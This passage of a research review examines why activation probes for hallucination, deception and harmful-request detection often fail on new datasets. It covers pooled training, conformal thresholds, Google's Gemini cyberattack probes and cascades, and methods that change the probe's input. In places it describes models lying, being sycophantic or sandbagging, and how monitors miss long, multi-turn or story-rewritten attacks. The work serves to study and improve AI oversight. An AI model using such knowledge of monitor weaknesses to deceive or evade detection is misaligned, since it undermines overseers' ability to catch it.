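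A probe can satisfy this penalty without learning anything about stability, because it receives $\delta$ as an input alongside the original activation. For example, the probe $\sigma(w^\top h+b-c\delta)$, where $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability and $c$ is positive, becomes less confident as $\delta$ grows, whatever the activation contains. Its penalty is always zero, and on unaltered text, where $\delta=0$, it is identical to an ordinary probe. The trained network may do something more useful, but the loss doesn't require it.

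Luan and colleagues compared their probe with an ordinary one on four language models and four question sets, using the area under the precision-recall curve. Theirs did better in 15 of the 16 comparisons, with an average gain of 2.3 points across all 16. The gains averaged 5.5 points on TriviaQA but only 0.3 on MMLU. Some of the improvement may come from the new probe's design, which also combines three layers through a small transformer. The results compare the methods on each question set, not across pairs of training and test datasets, so they don't measure how much the penalty helps when those datasets differ.

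The phrase "distribution shift" can also refer to a change that a detector measures within a single answer. HalluShift, a hallucination detector, calculates how the distribution of a model's internal states changes between layers and gives the results to a classifier as inputs. It doesn't penalise differences between datasets, and its inputs may behave differently on a new dataset. The detector that Alansari and colleagues tested in English and Arabic also used changes between layers, and it lost accuracy when the language changed.

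## Training a probe on many datasets at once

A developer can also weaken dataset cues without changing the loss, by training one probe on many datasets. Suppose, as before, that the average true and false activations in dataset $i$ differ by $d_i=g+f_i$, where $g$ is common to every dataset and $f_i$ is a cue peculiar to that one. If $n$ datasets are equally large and half of each is true, a mass-mean probe trained on all of them has the direction

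$$w=g+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}f_i.$$

The part common to all $n$ datasets keeps its full weight, while each cue specific to one dataset keeps only $1/n$ of its weight. Logistic regression with an L2 penalty works in a similar way. The penalty treats all directions equally, but weight on the common direction lowers the loss on every dataset, while weight on a cue lowers it on only one.

This works only if the datasets have different cues. If half of them share a cue, the probe still gives that cue half its original weight, however many datasets the developer adds. With the numbers used earlier (a truth component of 2, a cue of 6 and unit noise), the AUROC on a new dataset without the cue levels off at 0.78, whereas a probe that used only the truth component would score 0.92.

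Each dataset also has to contain both classes, in roughly equal proportions. Otherwise the difference between the pooled classes includes differences between the datasets. Most of the datasets in Fomin's collection of malicious and benign prompts have only one class, which may partly explain why pooling them left an 8.4-point AUROC gap on held-out datasets.

### Forty-one training datasets

Liu and colleagues ran the first large test of this idea. They assembled 49 datasets covering 17 kinds of task and trained on 41 of them, with up to 800 examples from each. The training datasets covered 14 kinds of task, including sentiment analysis, reading comprehension, arithmetic and paraphrase detection. They tested on the other eight datasets, which covered short factual questions, news summaries and sentence completion.

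Their probe uses the outputs of attention heads, the components of each layer that move information between token positions. LLaMA2-7b-chat, their main model, has 1,024 of these heads. They trained a small probe on each head's output at the last token, kept the one or two most accurate heads for each training dataset, and joined those heads' outputs into one vector for the final probe. They made all these choices using only the training tasks. Accuracy was at least 3 points higher with head outputs than with layer activations.

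A logistic regression probe trained only on TruthfulQA averaged 54% accuracy on the eight test datasets, and a mass-mean probe averaged 51%. Fine-tuning the whole model on TruthfulQA gave only 57%, so the probe's linear form was not the main problem. Asking the unmodified model whether each answer was correct gave 63%.

The next table gives the average accuracy on the same eight datasets after training on the large collection. The cross-task probes were trained without any data for the tested task. The training data for the cross-domain probes included the other datasets for that task, and the training data for the in-domain probes also included examples from the test dataset. One baseline uses the model's own verdict on an answer, and another accepts an answer if the model gives it a high enough probability.

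| Method | Cross-task | Cross-domain | In-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 64.8% | 66.1% | 68.7% |
| Answer probability | 60.9% | 62.6% | 67.5% |
| Logistic regression probe | 69.2% | 71.4% | 79.1% |
| Mass-mean probe | 70.5% | 69.5% | 71.6% |
| Fine-tuned model | 77.7% | 76.1% | 85.2% |

Training on many datasets raised accuracy on unseen tasks by 15 points for logistic regression and 20 for the mass-mean probe. Liu and colleagues take this as support for a universal truthfulness hyperplane, a single linear boundary that separates right from wrong answers on every task.

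The advantage over the baselines is smaller. On average, the cross-task mass-mean probe scores 3.4 points above the better baseline for each dataset. It gains between 1 and 2 points on the three sets of factual questions and loses 1.5 points on CoPA, which asks for causes and effects. The gain also varies between models. The mass-mean probe reached 77.1% in Mistral-7b, compared with 64.3% for answer probability, and 73.9% in LLaMA2-13b-chat, compared with 72.7% for asking the model.

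Some of the unseen tasks were also similar to the training tasks. Two of the test datasets are Natural Questions and TriviaQA with short answers, and the training collection includes versions of both with the answers rewritten as full sentences. For these two, the cross-task test changes the format more than the task.

GPT-4 may have introduced a cue shared across datasets. It wrote the wrong answers for several training datasets and four of the test datasets, while the right answers came from the original sources. A probe that recognised GPT-4's answers could therefore transfer without detecting errors. This seems most likely for the news summaries. When trained on examples from CNN/Daily Mail itself, logistic regression labelled 96% of its summaries correctly and the fine-tuned model 99%, although the original model was right on only 66% when asked. The instructions also allowed GPT-4 to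 make a false summary about five words longer than the true one, so length alone might help a probe tell them apart.

But a general sign of GPT-4's writing doesn't explain the results well. GPT-4 wrote the false summaries for both CNN/Daily Mail and XSum, the other news dataset, under the same instructions. Yet adding CNN/Daily Mail to the training data raised logistic regression's score on XSum by less than 2 points and lowered the mass-mean probe's score by 8. The cues that helped so much within each dataset seem to have been mostly specific to that dataset.

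### More datasets or more examples

Liu and colleagues varied the number of training tasks and the number of examples separately. Accuracy on unseen tasks generally rose as they added tasks, up to all 14. Surprisingly, 10 examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800.

The formula for the pooled direction suggests that this is because more examples reduce the random error in each class average, but only more datasets reduce the weight of the cues. Suppose activations vary along 100 coordinates with unit noise, and truth and the cues have the same sizes as before.

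| Training data | Total examples | AUROC on a new dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 1 dataset, 800 examples | 800 | 0.67 |
| 1 dataset, 32,800 examples | 32,800 | 0.67 |
| 41 datasets, 10 examples each | 410 | 0.88 |
| 41 datasets, 800 examples each | 32,800 | 0.90 |

In the Gaussian model, an AUROC of 0.90 allows an accuracy of about 82%, well above the 70% that the real probes reached. This may be because the real datasets share cues, or because their common direction is weaker than in this example. The probes also use a fixed threshold of zero, so shifts in the scores will have lowered their accuracy somewhat. And no probe can recognise an error if the model hasn't learned the right answer, a limit that Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

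Training on more tasks helped fine-tuning even more than it helped probes. With one training task, the fine-tuned model did worse on unseen tasks than the probe, but with all 14 it did much better. A flexible classifier can fit the cues of a single task more closely, so it may improve more when extra datasets make those cues unreliable.

When Liu and colleagues applied the probes trained on the original model to the fine-tuned model's activations, cross-task accuracy also rose, to 75.2% for logistic regression and 74.5% for mass-mean. Fine-tuning had evidently moved right and wrong answers further apart along directions the original model already had.

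### Six training tasks and a seventh

Azizian and colleagues got worse results with a smaller collection of datasets. They trained each probe on six of their seven question sets and tested it on the seventh. Its AUROC was always substantially lower than that of a probe trained on the seventh set. The best weighted sum of the six separate probes also scored lower, as described earlier.

Azizian and colleagues then trained one probe on all seven datasets, and it did only slightly worse than the seven separate probes. Adding up the weight vectors of the separate probes worked about equally well. This result fits a single shared direction just as well as it fits nearly orthogonal directions. The researchers see it as confirmation that the directions are nearly orthogonal, because they expect overlapping directions to interfere when added. But directions interfere only if they partly oppose each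 other, and seven identical probes would add up to a probe with exactly the same ranking.

A more complicated classifier did not help either. Azizian and colleagues built a "mixture of probes" from 16 small neural networks and a gate that routes each activation to some of them, and trained it on six tasks. Even when they chose its settings by performance on the target task, which a developer couldn't do, the mixture did worse than a linear probe trained on that task. It matched a linear probe trained on the same six tasks.

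They attribute this to the separate geometries of the tasks. However, we would expect the mixture to struggle even if the tasks shared a truth direction. The gate can learn to send arithmetic to one network and biology to another, but it has no training examples that show where to send an unfamiliar task. The networks can also learn cues specific to the six training tasks, as a linear probe can.

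These results conflict less with the larger study than they seem to, because the gains and losses are measured against different baselines. Liu and colleagues find a large gain over a probe trained only on TruthfulQA, while Azizian and colleagues find a large loss relative to a probe trained on the target dataset. In the larger study, logistic regression was similarly 10 points less accurate when it had no training data for the test task.

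The remaining difference could come from the number of training datasets or from the source of the answers. Azizian and colleagues labelled the model's own answers, and a model's own mistakes are answers to which it assigned a high probability. Mistakes supplied by a dataset may be easier to detect. In the small pilot by Lee and colleagues, a direction fitted to supplied answers failed on the model's own answers. The success with 41 datasets of mostly supplied answers therefore may not extend to detecting a model's own errors.

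### A stricter threshold as a fallback

Since the probes did not transfer reliably, Azizian and colleagues tried to limit the damage by accepting fewer answers. They used conformal prediction, which sets the threshold $\tau$ from a separate calibration set. Here, the method looks at the probe's scores for wrong answers and chooses $\tau$ so that no more than about 30% of them exceed it. If $f(h)$ is the score and $y=-1$ marks a wrong answer, this ensures that

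$$P\left(f(h)>\tau\mid y=-1\right)\le0.3$$

for new answers from the same distribution. An unseen task breaks that assumption. They therefore also tried a version designed for several tasks, which aims to keep the error rate down on most tasks instead of on the average example.

| Threshold | Wrong answers accepted, average | Wrong answers accepted, 80th percentile of tests | Right answers accepted, average |
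|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 34% | 69% | 52% |
| Standard conformal | 25% | 47% | 56% |
| Multi-task conformal | 9% | 23% | 24% |

Standard calibration met the 30% target on average, but in a fifth of the tests the probe accepted at least 47% of the wrong answers. The multi-task version met the target much more consistently, but it rejected three-quarters of the right answers.

The method's guarantee is weakly supported here. It needs many calibration tasks, and to get enough, Azizian and colleagues split the few they had into random groups of 1,000 examples. Random pieces of one task resemble each other far more than a new task resembles any of them. The stricter threshold did well in this experiment, but a task less like the other six could still exceed the limit.

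### Joint training with the target included

Ying and colleagues report much better results from joint training. Their probes for ordinary kinds of truth had failed on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies. But a single probe trained on all their domains, including both kinds of lie, did well on every domain, about as well as the best probe for each.

Azizian and colleagues ran essentially the same experiment when they trained one probe on all seven question sets, and they got similar results. Yet Ying and colleagues conclude that domain-general truth directions exist, while Azizian and colleagues call the geometries of truth "irreconcilable". The success of joint training is evidence against the claim that no single direction can work for all the tasks, but it doesn't show that a probe would find that direction without examples from the target task.

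A small example shows why including data from the target dataset in training matters so much. Suppose one coordinate represents whether a statement is true and another whether it meets the user's expectations, both with unit noise. In ordinary statements, honest examples are both true and expected, and their average minus the dishonest average is $(2,2)$. In the expectation-inverted set, honest examples are false but expected, so the difference is $(-2,2)$. A mass-mean probe trained only on ordinary statements has the direction $(2,2)$ and scores 0.50 on the inverted set. Training on equal amounts of both gives the direction $(0,2)$, which scores 0.92 on each.

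The direction $(0,2)$ was already available, but nothing in the ordinary statements favored it. It ignores whether a statement is true, so it is not a truth direction. On a third dataset where only truth distinguished the classes, with a difference of $(2,0)$, the jointly trained probe would score 0.50. A detector of literal truth alone could not have succeeded on both datasets in this example, or on all the domains where the real probe worked.

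Several directions can fit the same training domains. Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations, trained another, and repeated the process. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical claims to 100% on an insider-trading scenario. Later directions also did well in every domain, although each was at right angles to all the earlier ones. These directions could behave quite differently on a new domain.

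Ying and colleagues suggest that detectors must still be trained on sycophantic examples to detect sycophantic lies reliably, and they warn that even broadly trained detectors may miss new kinds of deception. They advise making the training data as diverse as possible without assuming that it covers everything.

### From new styles to new kinds of deception

Kumar tested a narrower kind of variety with the Gemma 3 models. The main dataset contains two answers to each of 1,000 factual questions, one given after the model was told to be honest and one after it was told to answer falsely. Probes trained on these answers had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on new examples. Kumar then told the models to answer in one of eight styles, such as that of a pirate, a robot or a poet, while still telling them to be honest or dishonest.

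The average AUROC across the eight styles fell to 0.652 in the 1B model, 0.759 in the 4B, 0.609 in the 12B and 0.485 in the 27B. Kumar suggests that larger models follow style instructions more faithfully and so overwrite the features the probe had learned. To fix this, he added pirate, formal, robotic and poetic answers to the training data for the 4B and 27B models. On Shakespearean, childlike, slang and sarcastic answers, the new probes averaged 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.983 for the 27B.

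For the second experiment, Kumar switched from layer 27 to layer 34 in the 27B model. Most of that model's apparent recovery from chance did not come from training the probe on more styles. The table compares results on the same four held-out styles.

| Model | Clean training, first experiment | Clean training, second experiment | Training with four styles added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 0.778 | 0.916 | 0.979 |
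| 27B | 0.485 | 0.921 | 0.983 |

In the 27B model, the probe trained on clean data already scored 0.921 at the new layer, so adding styles to its training data raised its score by only 0.062. The stylised examples may also have helped indirectly, because Kumar reselected the layer during the augmented training. Still, the choice of layer accounts for most of the difference, so his claim that the collapse was entirely an artefact of the training data is too strong.

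A gain of 0.06 on unseen styles is still useful, and we would expect it from pooling. Pirate vocabulary and poetic phrasing have little in common, and neither distinguishes honest from dishonest answers when each style contains both. The probe therefore has to give more weight to whatever separates honest from dishonest answers across all the styles.

That includes the instruction itself. Between 29% and 41% of the answers labelled deceptive were actually correct, because the model had failed to lie as instructed. The probes for the 4B and 27B models detected these correct answers just as well as the real lies, with an AUROC of at least 0.998 for both. Kumar concludes that the probe detects the deceptive prompt, whether or not the model deceives. Every style has the same contrast between instructions, so adding styles can't reduce the probe's reliance on this cue.

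The augmentation experiment tested probes on new styles but not on new kinds of deception, so we can't assume that the benefit extends to those. The original probes transferred badly between requested lies, role-played lies and contradicted beliefs. When Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned models as lie detectors, combining several kinds of lie did not improve detection of new kinds. More promisingly, von Klinski and colleagues added examples in which truth and obedience conflict, and their probe did very well on characters it had never seen. Adding a few datasets in which a suspected cue doesn't predict the label may help more than adding many in which it does.

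### Production probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), Google tested probes under changes that occur in a commercial product. The probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash and flag requests for help with cyberattacks. This is difficult because many harmless requests look similar. For example, a programmer trying to fix a security hole may ask much the same question as someone trying to exploit it.

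The training data had about 3,200 examples, nearly all short, and only 41 were attacks spread over several turns of conversation. The test data included ordinary prompts from a different Google product, harmless security questions, longer conversations and known jailbreaks. It also included attack requests that another model had rewritten as stories, and prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens because they contained whole codebases.

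Very long prompts cause trouble for a probe that averages its scores over all tokens. If 100 tokens of an attack score 5 and the other 899,900 tokens score 0, the average is only 0.0006. An attention probe replaces the plain average with learned weights, but these can also become too diluted in a long prompt. Kramár and colleagues therefore compute a weighted average within each window of 10 tokens and take the highest:

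$$\bar v_t=\frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t}\alpha_j},\qquad \text{score}=\max_t\bar v_t.$$

Here $v_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $\alpha_j$ is its weight. A short attack now produces the same high-scoring window whether the surrounding text has a thousand tokens or a million. The table compares this rolling-window probe with the alternatives, including prompting Gemini 2.5 Flash itself to classify the request.

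| Classifier | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Story attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 35.5% |
| Rolling-window probe | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

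Adding long prompts to the training data almost solved the problem of long attacks, but training took 22 times as much compute. The rolling-window probe did nearly as well without any long training examples, so a suitable architecture can largely substitute for suitable data when prompts get longer. However, a longer text gives the probe more chances to score a harmless window highly. Two variants that used a maximum score flagged 44% and 82% of the long harmless prompts.

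Neither change helped as much with the other shifts. Training on long prompts reduced the share of missed story attacks from 43.4% to 35.5%, and the rolling window hardly changed it. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad transfer requires both a good architecture and diverse training data. But their main results directly compare different training data only for long prompts, so they provide less evidence about whether adding other kinds of examples helps.

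Kramár and colleagues summarise performance with a weighted average of error rates, in which false alarms on ordinary traffic count most. The average was 3.53% for the attention probe, 2.64% for the rolling-window probe, 2.38% for the attention probe trained on long prompts and 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The stated weight for missed attacks is 5, but these figures match a weight of 2. The four classifiers rank in the same order with either weight. The rolling-window probe's advantage over the ordinary attention probe is unlikely to come from a lucky random seed, because it did better in more than 99.6% of comparisons when they repeatedly resampled the results of 100 training runs for each probe.

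### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

Kramár and colleagues also combined the probe with a language model in a cascade. The probe gives every prompt a score $s$. The system accepts the prompt when $s\le\tau_1$, flags it when $s\ge\tau_2$, and sends it to the language model only when $s$ lies between the two thresholds.

The rolling-window probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model classifier. Using the probe and passing about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than either classifier alone, and a cascade like this could beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. The confidence intervals mostly overlap, so the cost saving is much clearer than the accuracy gain. Google has since used these findings to deploy probes in user-facing versions of Gemini.

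A cascade can correct a probe's mistakes only where the probe is unsure, and a probe may be confidently wrong on unfamiliar kinds of examples. The averaging probe, for instance, gives a long attack nearly the same low score as harmless code, so the cascade might never send the attack to the language model. Probes that rank examples backwards on a new dataset, as some of Kumar's did, would also make many of their errors far from the threshold. A developer could look for such failures by sending the language model a random sample of the prompts the probe scored confidently.

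## Changing what the probe reads

A probe can't use a dataset cue that is missing from its input. In the encyclopaedia-and-forum example, a probe that received only the truth coordinate would score 0.92 on every dataset, with no new loss or extra training data. Several methods try to approximate this input by changing the prompt or by giving the probe only part of the activation. Others replace or supplement the activation with a few summary numbers. It is hard to decide what to keep without labels from the new dataset. A researcher who tries several options on that dataset and reports the best one has used labels that a developer wouldn't have.

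### Prompts that ask for a judgement

*Prompt-Guided Internal States for Hallucination Detection of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced PRISM, which changes only the prompt. It puts the text being tested into a prompt, runs the model on it and passes the resulting internal states to an existing detector. *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators* (Ha and Vo, 2025) describes the prompt as the statement plus a question about whether it is correct. PRISM aims to make truth more prominent in the activation and more consistent across subjects, so that the detector needs training data from only one subject. The model needs one extra pass to read the text again inside the prompt, but it doesn't generate anything new.

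Zhang and colleagues report significantly better transfer between domains. Ha and Vo point out that the tests varied the topic of true-or-false statements but not the task. In the later comparison by Deng and colleagues, PRISM greatly improved Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, but only to the level of the best training-free detector.

Experiments by Poulis and colleagues suggest that such a prompt can help a probe transfer from arithmetic to simple facts. They compared bare statements with prompts that put an instruction before the statement and "Answer:" after it, with the probe reading the last token. At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on bare statements of two-operation arithmetic transferred only weakly to simple facts about cities. With instructions, the average AUROC on those facts was 0.96. The wording of the instruction mattered little, since probes trained with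 different instructions had very similar directions.

The instructions did not fix transfer to harder tasks. Probes trained on simple facts still failed when the model had to count over a list of five cities, and transfer to longer arithmetic stayed poor. Poulis and colleagues attribute this to the activations, where true and false examples remain heavily mixed.

A simpler explanation for both results may be that a probe at the colon after "Answer:" just reads the answer the model is about to give. Such a probe would transfer well between tasks that the model can answer correctly in one pass and badly to tasks that it can't. The right baseline would then be the model's own answers, but Poulis and colleagues did not analyse them.

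### Keeping a few components

A researcher can also discard most of the activation instead of changing it. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, a 2026 workshop paper, keeps a small subset of the principal components of the training activations, projects every activation onto them and trains a linear probe on the result. With some subsets, a deception probe for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct performed almost as well on three other datasets as probes trained on those datasets.

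This shows that good subsets exist, but a developer still has to find one. Twenty components have more than a million subsets, and the one that does best on the target data will look better than it is. The paper therefore also tests a way to choose components without target labels. A language model reads the examples that score highest and lowest on each component and judges whether the contrast suggests a form of deception that would transfer. The probe then uses the highest-rated components.

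This choice closed 78% of the gap between the ordinary probe and one trained on the target dataset for reports about insider trading, but only 25% for sandbagging. For example, if the ordinary probe scored 0.60 and the target-trained one 0.95, the new probe would score 0.87 on insider trading and 0.69 on sandbagging. The judge adds work for each component, but only once, before the probe goes into use.

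Selecting components can't separate truth from a cue if the two always coincide in training. In the encyclopaedia-and-forum example, the class averages are $(1,3)$ and $(-1,-3)$ and the noise has unit variance, so the covariance matrix of the activations is

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&3\\3&10\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its principal components are $(1,3)$, with variance 11, and $(3,-1)$, with variance 1. The first is the mass-mean probe, which relies mainly on the cue. The two classes have the same average along the second, so the training labels give no reason to use it. Selecting components can help only when truth and the cue vary separately enough in the training data to fall into different components.

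### Directions from personas

Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, avoid this problem by taking the components from a separate set of texts. They instructed Llama 3.2-3B to play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor and a cover-up operator, and seven honest ones, such as a fact-checker and a whistleblower. Each character, along with the default assistant, answered ten questions about whether to disclose awkward information, under two versions of its instructions.

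They averaged the layer-14 activations over the tokens of each response, then over all of a character's responses, to get one vector per character. After subtracting the average of these vectors, they computed the principal components and kept the first three. A logistic regression probe trained on an ordinary deception dataset then received three numbers per example instead of the whole activation. They built a second set of components for sycophancy in the same way.

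The first component cleanly separated the honest characters from the deceptive ones, and the default assistant fell near the honest group. Across five deception and five sycophancy datasets, the probes that read only three numbers transferred better than ordinary probes for most pairs of datasets, but some did worse on the dataset they were trained on. Computing the deception components requires 320 model responses, after which the projection takes almost no compute.

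The largest gains came where the ordinary probe had transferred worst, but such gains don't by themselves show that the new probe works. If an ordinary probe has an AUROC of 0.25 on another dataset because it relies on a reversed cue, replacing it with a random direction, which detects nothing, would raise the expected AUROC to 0.50. The gains should therefore be compared with those from random projections and from components from the training dataset, both of which Mahadik and Skapars used as controls. The test sets are also small. Those for sycophancy have between 22 and 40 examples, so an AUROC near chance has a standard error of at least 0.09.

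The method needs no labels from the target dataset, but the results may have influenced the choice of characters. Mahadik and Skapars explored several families of deceptive characters and observed that adding more didn't always improve performance. All the characters also follow instructions, so the first component might represent playing a deceptive character on request. Von Klinski and colleagues found that probes for instructed dishonesty often track the instruction.

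### Removing the question from the answer

Yao, Feng and Xia (2026), in *When Answers Stray from Questions*, remove a different direction from every example. They take the activation $h_Q$ at the last token of the question and $h_A$ at the last token of the answer, and subtract the part of the answer's activation that lies along the question's:

$$v_\perp=h_A-\frac{h_A^\top h_Q}{\lVert h_Q\rVert^2}\,h_Q.$$

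Suppose the first coordinate represents the topic and the second represents truth. A biology question has the activation $(3,0)$ and its true answer $(3,1)$, while a trivia question has $(-3,0)$ and its true answer $(-3,1)$. Subtracting the question's activation from the answer's removes the topic and leaves $(0,1)$, the truth component, in both cases. Fomin's experiment instead removed the same 16 directions from every prompt, which lowered overall accuracy.

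Yao and colleagues do this at every layer, then rank the layers by how far apart the average right and wrong answers are relative to their spread. The ranking penalises layers that resemble ones already chosen. They keep the coordinates within each selected layer that account for 90% of the total separation score. A small neural network then classifies these coordinates.

They trained the detector on TriviaQA, SQuAD and Natural Questions and tested it on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. Each pair of numbers in the table is the AUROC on BioASQ, first after training on BioASQ itself and then after training on the other three datasets. One version of the detector reads only $v_\perp$, and another also reads the question's activation. SINdex samples ten answers and measures how well they agree in meaning. It needs no training, so it has one score.

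| Model | Azaria and Mitchell's classifier | $v_\perp$ only | $v_\perp$ and question | SINdex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2-2b | 0.757 → 0.592 | 0.746 → 0.722 | 0.811 → 0.710 | 0.729 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.792 → 0.568 | 0.775 → 0.756 | 0.835 → 0.653 | 0.792 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.817 → 0.553 | 0.784 → 0.767 | 0.857 → 0.716 | 0.805 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.832 → 0.636 | 0.800 → 0.775 | 0.860 → 0.743 | 0.814 |

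The version with only $v_\perp$ loses about 2 points when moved to BioASQ, while Azaria and Mitchell's classifier loses between 17 and 26. Adding the question's activation gives the best result on familiar data but makes transfer worse. The method adds only about 2% to the time needed to generate an answer.

Yao and colleagues' method gains at most 19 points over the best baseline for each model. They describe the gain as up to 21 points over the best detector that uses internal states. But 21 points is the gain over Azaria and Mitchell's classifier in Qwen3-14B, where another detector does better than that classifier.

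Removing the question accounts for only part of the gain. When Yao and colleagues kept their method of selecting coordinates but used the answer's ordinary activation, the transferred AUROC in Qwen3-14B was 0.661. So other changes to the detector account for 11 of the 21 points, and the subtraction adds about as many. In the 30B model, the subtraction adds 5 of the 14 points.

A probe that read only the question did surprisingly well, scoring 0.711 and 0.730 in the two Qwen models. It has no access to the model's answer, so it must be predicting which questions the model will get wrong. That is useful for deciding when to distrust a model, but it can't show which of two answers to the same question is right. The full method beats this probe by 5.6 points in the 14B model and 4.5 in the 30B.

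SINdex outperformed the transferred detector on all four models, though it has to generate ten more answers. On the two Qwen models, the much simpler method of prompting the model to judge its own answer also outperformed the detector, with AUROCs of 0.792 and 0.793.

The selection uses no labels from BioASQ, so this is a fairer test than searching over components on the target data. But choosing coordinates by their separation in training can favour cues. In the encyclopaedia-and-forum example, the separation score is 2 for truth and 18 for the cue, so a 90% threshold would keep only the cue. The subtraction has to remove the cue first, which works only if the question contains the cue. The results also come from one target dataset and one random seed.

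### Comparing an answer with altered copies

Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, compare an answer with slightly different versions of itself. They study three statistics that need no training, including the "hidden score", which measures the volume that the activations of a text's tokens span. The values of such statistics differ so much between subjects that a single threshold fails. For the smallest errors, the hidden score had an AUROC of 0.88 on multiplication, 0.66 on historical dates and 0.51 on counting words, but 0.56 on all three together.

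Their normalisation first finds the number that the response gives as its answer. It then makes six copies of the response, adding −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5 to that number, and runs the model on each. If $f$ is the statistic for the original response, and $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the statistic over the copies, the new score is

$$f^*=\frac{f-\mu}{s}.$$

Suppose a correct product scores 10 and its copies score 11, 11, 12, 12, 13 and 13. Then $\mu=12$, $s=0.82$ and $f^*=-2.4$. If all the scores for historical dates are 10 higher, $f^*$ is still −2.4, so the same threshold can work for both subjects. Across all three subjects together, the normalised hidden score had an AUROC of 0.96, a gain of 40 points. The smallest gain among the three statistics was 34 points.

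Aligning the subjects can't explain the whole improvement, because 0.96 is higher than the original score within any one subject. The copies must also provide new information. When a wrong answer is off by 1, 2 or 5, one of the copies contains the right answer, so the model can process the truth alongside the error. Real errors are harder to test this way. If a model names the wrong author, the developer needs a list of plausible alternatives, and the right name may not be on it.

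The normalisation also needs six extra passes through the model. Those passes would give the probability of each alternative answer, a natural baseline. Yeats and colleagues applied the normalisation to fixed statistics on artificial questions, so its benefit for trained probes is unknown.

### Adding output probabilities

Ha and Vo keep the activation as an input and add a few features that should mean much the same thing in every dataset. For multiple-choice questions, these are the probabilities of the four options, sorted from highest to lowest, and their entropy, which is high when the probabilities are close to equal. For short answers, they are the average and the most extreme token uncertainty. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, predicts whether the answer is right.

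They trained on one or two datasets and tested on another with the same answer format. Each row of the table gives the average AUROC over nine such tests. The table also includes the average for training and testing on the same dataset, as a ceiling.

| Model and format | Same dataset, activation only | New dataset, activation only | New dataset, features added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
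| Mistral-7B, multiple choice | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Llama2-7B, short answers | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Mistral-7B, short answers | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

The added features raised the AUROC in 32 of the 36 tests and required almost no extra computation, because the model already computes these probabilities. One of the largest gains was for a Llama2-7B detector trained on SQuAD, whose AUROC on TriviaQA rose from 0.669 to 0.782, close to the 0.796 of a detector trained on TriviaQA. But the tests only compared activations with and without the added features, so they don't show whether the activations still contribute anything, or whether the probabilities alone would have transferred better.

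All four failures occurred with Llama2-7B and involved SWAG, which asks for the most likely continuation of a scene. When trained on SWAG, the forest relied more on individual coordinates of the activation than on the probabilities. This can happen whenever robust features are added to fragile ones, because training does not favor features that are likely to work on other datasets.

Ha and Vo kept only the 300 coordinates that correlated best with the training labels. They expected the added features to help most with these 300, less with the whole layer and least with five layers. This order appeared in 7 of 9 tests for three of the four combinations of model and format, but in only 3 of 9 for Llama2-7B on multiple-choice questions. This kind of selection keeps any cue that predicts the training labels well.

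### Changes across layers and turns

Some methods give the probe measurements of change instead of the activation itself. ICR Probe, which tracks how the internal states change from layer to layer, lost an average of 8.61% when its developers moved it to another dataset, a modest improvement on the 10.18% lost by an ordinary activation probe. Its advantage over Azaria and Mitchell's classifier was much larger in Deng and colleagues' comparison, so the benefit evidently depends heavily on the datasets and on which ordinary probe it is compared with. ICR Probe doesn't need the model to generate more text, because it uses quantities from the original pass.

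Deng and colleagues' own method, SpikeScore, continues a simulated dialogue for several turns after the model's first answer and scores each turn with a detector. It then measures how abruptly the scores fluctuate, on the premise that conversations that start from a hallucination will be less stable.

Suppose the scores are 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3 after a correct answer, and 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.6 after a hallucination. If a new dataset raises every score by the same amount, the fluctuations don't change, so SpikeScore doesn't either. The size of the fluctuations would also stay the same if the detector ranked right and wrong answers backwards. But the scores must still respond to something relevant, and they may fluctuate for other reasons, such as a change of subject in the dialogue. The method also takes a lot of compute, because the model must generate several more turns for each answer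 being checked.

### Accuracy on familiar data and robustness

These methods are hard to compare from their own papers, because the studies change the classifier, labels and datasets along with the input. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) varied these choices separately. It compared 19 kinds of input using the same linear probe on seven datasets in three formats (short answers, yes-or-no verification and multiple choice). The inputs included whole activations, attention patterns, output probabilities and measures of how widely the internal states spread. The study included none of the methods described above, so it tests the general idea of changing the input rather than these versions of it.

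On familiar data, raw activations and attention patterns were among the strongest features, and more elaborate ones brought no consistent improvement. A probe on the activation needed only about 128 to 256 labelled examples to do well. The advantage of raw activations narrowed considerably when the test dataset changed, especially when the format changed too. Compact features, such as the ten highest token probabilities or the spread of the internal states, lost less performance.

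We would expect this trade-off from the encyclopaedia-and-forum example. A mass-mean probe on the whole activation scores 1.00 in training and 0.67 on a dataset where the cue is constant. A confidence feature that separated the classes by one standard deviation in both datasets would score 0.76 on each, so it would look much worse in training but transfer better. A richer input gives the probe more useful information but also more cues that may not transfer, and both raise its score on familiar data.

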